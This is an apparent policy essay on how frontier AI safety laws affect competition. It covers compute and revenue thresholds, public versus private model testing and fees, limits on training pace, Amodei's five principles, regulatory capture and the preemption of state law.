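A compute threshold is predictable and treats rich and poor companies alike if they use the same amount of compute to train their models. A revenue threshold spares newcomers, but a model from a developer with few customers can be just as dangerous. A capability threshold tracks the danger most closely, but a developer may have to pay for difficult tests to learn whether the law covers it.

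Legislators can use different thresholds for different duties. Protection against theft, tests for dangerous abilities and incident reports should depend on compute or capability, because a stolen model is equally dangerous whoever trained it. Fees, registration and yearly audits of management can depend on revenue. Duties that grow gradually are better than duties that all begin at one threshold. If crossing California's $500 million revenue threshold cost $20 million a year, a developer that kept 60 cents of each extra dollar of revenue would need about $33 million more in revenue to cover that cost.

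Start-ups dispute that the $500 million exemptions spare them higher compliance burdens, according to Lawfare. They may be right if their customers or investors demand the same documents that the law requires of large developers. Legislators could check by asking start-ups what they have spent on compliance since SB 53 took effect.

### Who tests, and who pays

In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), Amodei proposed compulsory testing of models above a compute threshold for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. A government agency or licensed private organisations could do the testing. In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a commentary on a rival proposal from OpenAI, Fatima Faisal Khan argues that with only about five frontier laboratories, government assessment could be faster and more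 independent than a private assessment industry built from scratch.

Private assessors could expand more easily than a government tester if the number of developers grew. But New York's vehicle emissions inspectors were lenient when drivers could go elsewhere, and a private assessor might also serve its largest clients first. If legislators choose private testing, an official should assign assessors to developers.

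Public testing also helps newcomers because the government can charge each developer according to its revenue. If five developers had annual revenues of $50 billion, $30 billion, $15 billion, $5 billion and $100 million, a testing agency that cost $60 million a year could charge each of them $12 million, or 12% of the smallest developer's revenue. A 0.06% levy on revenue would raise about the same total, and the smallest developer would pay $60,000.

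Tests for weapons risks may also need classified information, specialist scientists and secure computers, which a start-up can hardly obtain even if it has the money. A shared government facility could provide them to every developer on the same terms. Frazier suggests joint research on alignment, modelled on the chipmakers' consortium Sematech, and public computing projects such as California's planned CalCompute.

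Providing public computing power for training could add another frontier developer. In the racing model by Jensen and colleagues, a small subsidy could make the race more dangerous. Reserving the public computers for safety tests would reduce that risk but not remove it, because a developer could then move its own computers from testing to training.

### A pace set by law

A legal limit on the speed of development, unlike an agreement between rivals, binds every developer in the country, and those that obey it are not a cartel. Legislators also have to defend it in public. But it can still benefit the leading firms as a cartel might, by preserving the current ranking of developers.

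Whether a limit on training computation keeps challengers from catching up depends on its formula. Suppose the leader's largest model used 10^27 operations and a challenger's largest used 10^26. One law might let each developer double its own largest training run every year. After four years the leader could use 1.6 × 10^28 operations and the challenger 1.6 × 10^27, still a tenth as many, however much money the challenger raised. Another law might set a single ceiling of 10^27 for all developers and double it every year. The leader could advance just as fast, but the challenger could catch up as soon as it could pay for the computers.

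A common ceiling might bring more developers close together at the frontier, which is dangerous in many models of AI races. But developers would have less to gain from hurrying if none could exceed the ceiling, though they could still race to use their computing power more efficiently.

### Amodei's five principles

In November 2026 Amodei set out five principles for a federal law. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) reported that the principles had a chilly reception outside Anthropic. *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) reported that their prospects may improve in January, when Democrats take control of both chambers. The last column of this table lists ways a drafter could protect newcomers.

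| Principle | Effect on a newcomer | Possible protection |
|---|---|---|
| Risk assessments whenever training or internal use of a new frontier model begins | Modest staff costs | Standard forms and published examples |
| Compulsory testing by agencies or licensed third parties | Fees and delay | Fees based on revenue, and a deadline for the tester |
| Evaluators inside each company, with roughly an employee's access | A heavy burden on a small team | Evaluators who divide their time among small developers |
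| A speed limit on AI that improves AI | Depends on which models have to wait | Comparison with the best model in the industry |
| Pacing the frontier | Depends on the formula | The same limit for every developer |

The speed limit is a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days, which an agency could extend. During that time, no one could use a frontier model with "significantly greater capabilities" to improve later frontier models. Lifland estimates that the rule would delay the full automation of AI research by a median of about two months.

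The ninety-day wait's effect on competition depends on which model a new model must surpass to trigger it. A challenger's first strong model might only match what the leaders built five months earlier. If the law compared that model with the challenger's own previous one, the challenger would have to wait even though its rivals were already using equally capable models for research. If the law compared new models with the best model already in use anywhere, only the leader would have to wait. Ninety days is more than half of a five-month lead, so the second comparison could help challengers considerably. The law would also have to stop the leader's customers from using the new model to build their own frontier models.

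For the fifth principle, Amodei prefers blocking models that reach certain levels of capability without matching improvements in safety. The leading developer would usually be the first to reach each level and need a safeguard. Followers would benefit if the leader published its safeguard, but if the leader kept it secret or patented it, the rule could protect the leader from competition for years. The law might therefore require developers to license any safeguard that others need for approval.

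Amodei also wants any decision to block a model to follow a well-defined process. That would help newcomers, who are less likely to know the officials involved. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, says the Trump administration regularly blocks the release of frontier models without specifying its criteria.

### The charge of capture

In September Amodei acknowledged that Anthropic's support for regulation gets it accused of regulatory capture. The accusation can hold even if everyone involved is sincere. In 1971 the economist George Stigler argued that industries generally obtain the regulation that governs them, and that firms with enough political influence use regulation to keep out new rivals. The leading AI developers also have most of the expertise, so they can supply the tests, the experts and even the draft laws, and officials may come to recognise only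 those companies' practices as safe. Khan warns that an agency that keeps updating its standards is always open to influence from whoever knows most. Even if each new requirement is sensible, outsiders may be unable to meet them all after ten years.

The market leader also gains from any rule that keeps competitors in their current positions. Karpf notes that when Amodei called for a slowdown, Anthropic had just completed two profitable quarters, was beating OpenAI and was boasting of a $30 trillion potential market.

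Supporters of these laws reply that the thresholds exempt small firms. This is a good answer to the complaint that safety laws will crush ordinary AI start-ups, since most of them never train a frontier model, but it is weak for the few companies that could challenge the leaders, because they have to cross the thresholds to do so. Khan calls audits and evaluations before release a "tollbooth" at that point. SB 53's requirements are probably too light to protect anyone from competition, so the criticism is more convincing as a forecast about licences and blocking powers than as a description of current law.

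Capture can also make a law too weak. In October a draft bill by Anthropic leaked, and safety advocates complained that it would make a dangerous model harder to stop (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*). Anthropic explained that it had shared the text with a small number of congressional offices (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*). A weak law could protect established developers from stricter rules, even though it would not keep newcomers out.

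In passages of his November essay that Mowshowitz quotes, Amodei says that states should remain free to go further than federal law in most areas, and that complying with federal law should not protect developers from liability. Both positions could cost Anthropic money, which is some evidence against the charge.

### Signs of capture in a draft bill

A reader of a draft bill can look for clauses that favour established developers without making anyone safer:

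- It exempts models already on sale, or presumes that they are safe.
- It demands years of experience, a minimum amount of capital or a particular committee, when a test of the model or its security would do.
- It gives current developers a majority on the body that writes the standards, or lets that body change them without public consultation.
- It charges every developer the same fee.
- It sets no deadline for decisions and offers no appeal.
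- It overrides state laws before the federal tests that are supposed to replace them exist.

Any of these could have an innocent explanation, so the reader should ask the sponsor for one. Deadlines, for instance, can be dangerous. Under OpenAI's proposal, a developer could release its model if the government's testers had not finished in time. A safer rule would let the testers extend the deadline if they published their reasons and give them enough staff to make extensions rare.

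Overriding state law is the hardest item to judge. A newcomer would rather follow one set of rules than several, but states can act when a federal agency has become too close to the companies it oversees. The advertising watchdog Check My Ads argues that even a doubtful claim that federal law overrides state law can make litigation so expensive that states give up.

In September 2026, a bipartisan group of 26 state attorneys general called on Congress to regulate AI, according to the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Calls on Congress to Protect Americans with Comprehensive Framework* (2026). They wanted federal oversight of safety testing, leaders who could make safety decisions "unburdened by profit maximization", and international cooperation on the pace of AI development. They also wanted Congress to leave state laws in force and let state officials enforce the federal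 rules. The demands listed in the announcement do not mention competition between developers.

In *Attorney General Phil Weiser letter to Congress*, Colorado's attorney general, whose office joined that group, urged a commitment to "protecting consumers, encouraging competition, and enabling trust". He thought the best law would override the states in most areas but let their attorneys general enforce the federal standards. A newcomer would then have one set of rules to follow, and states could still sue the leading developers even if a federal agency favoured them.
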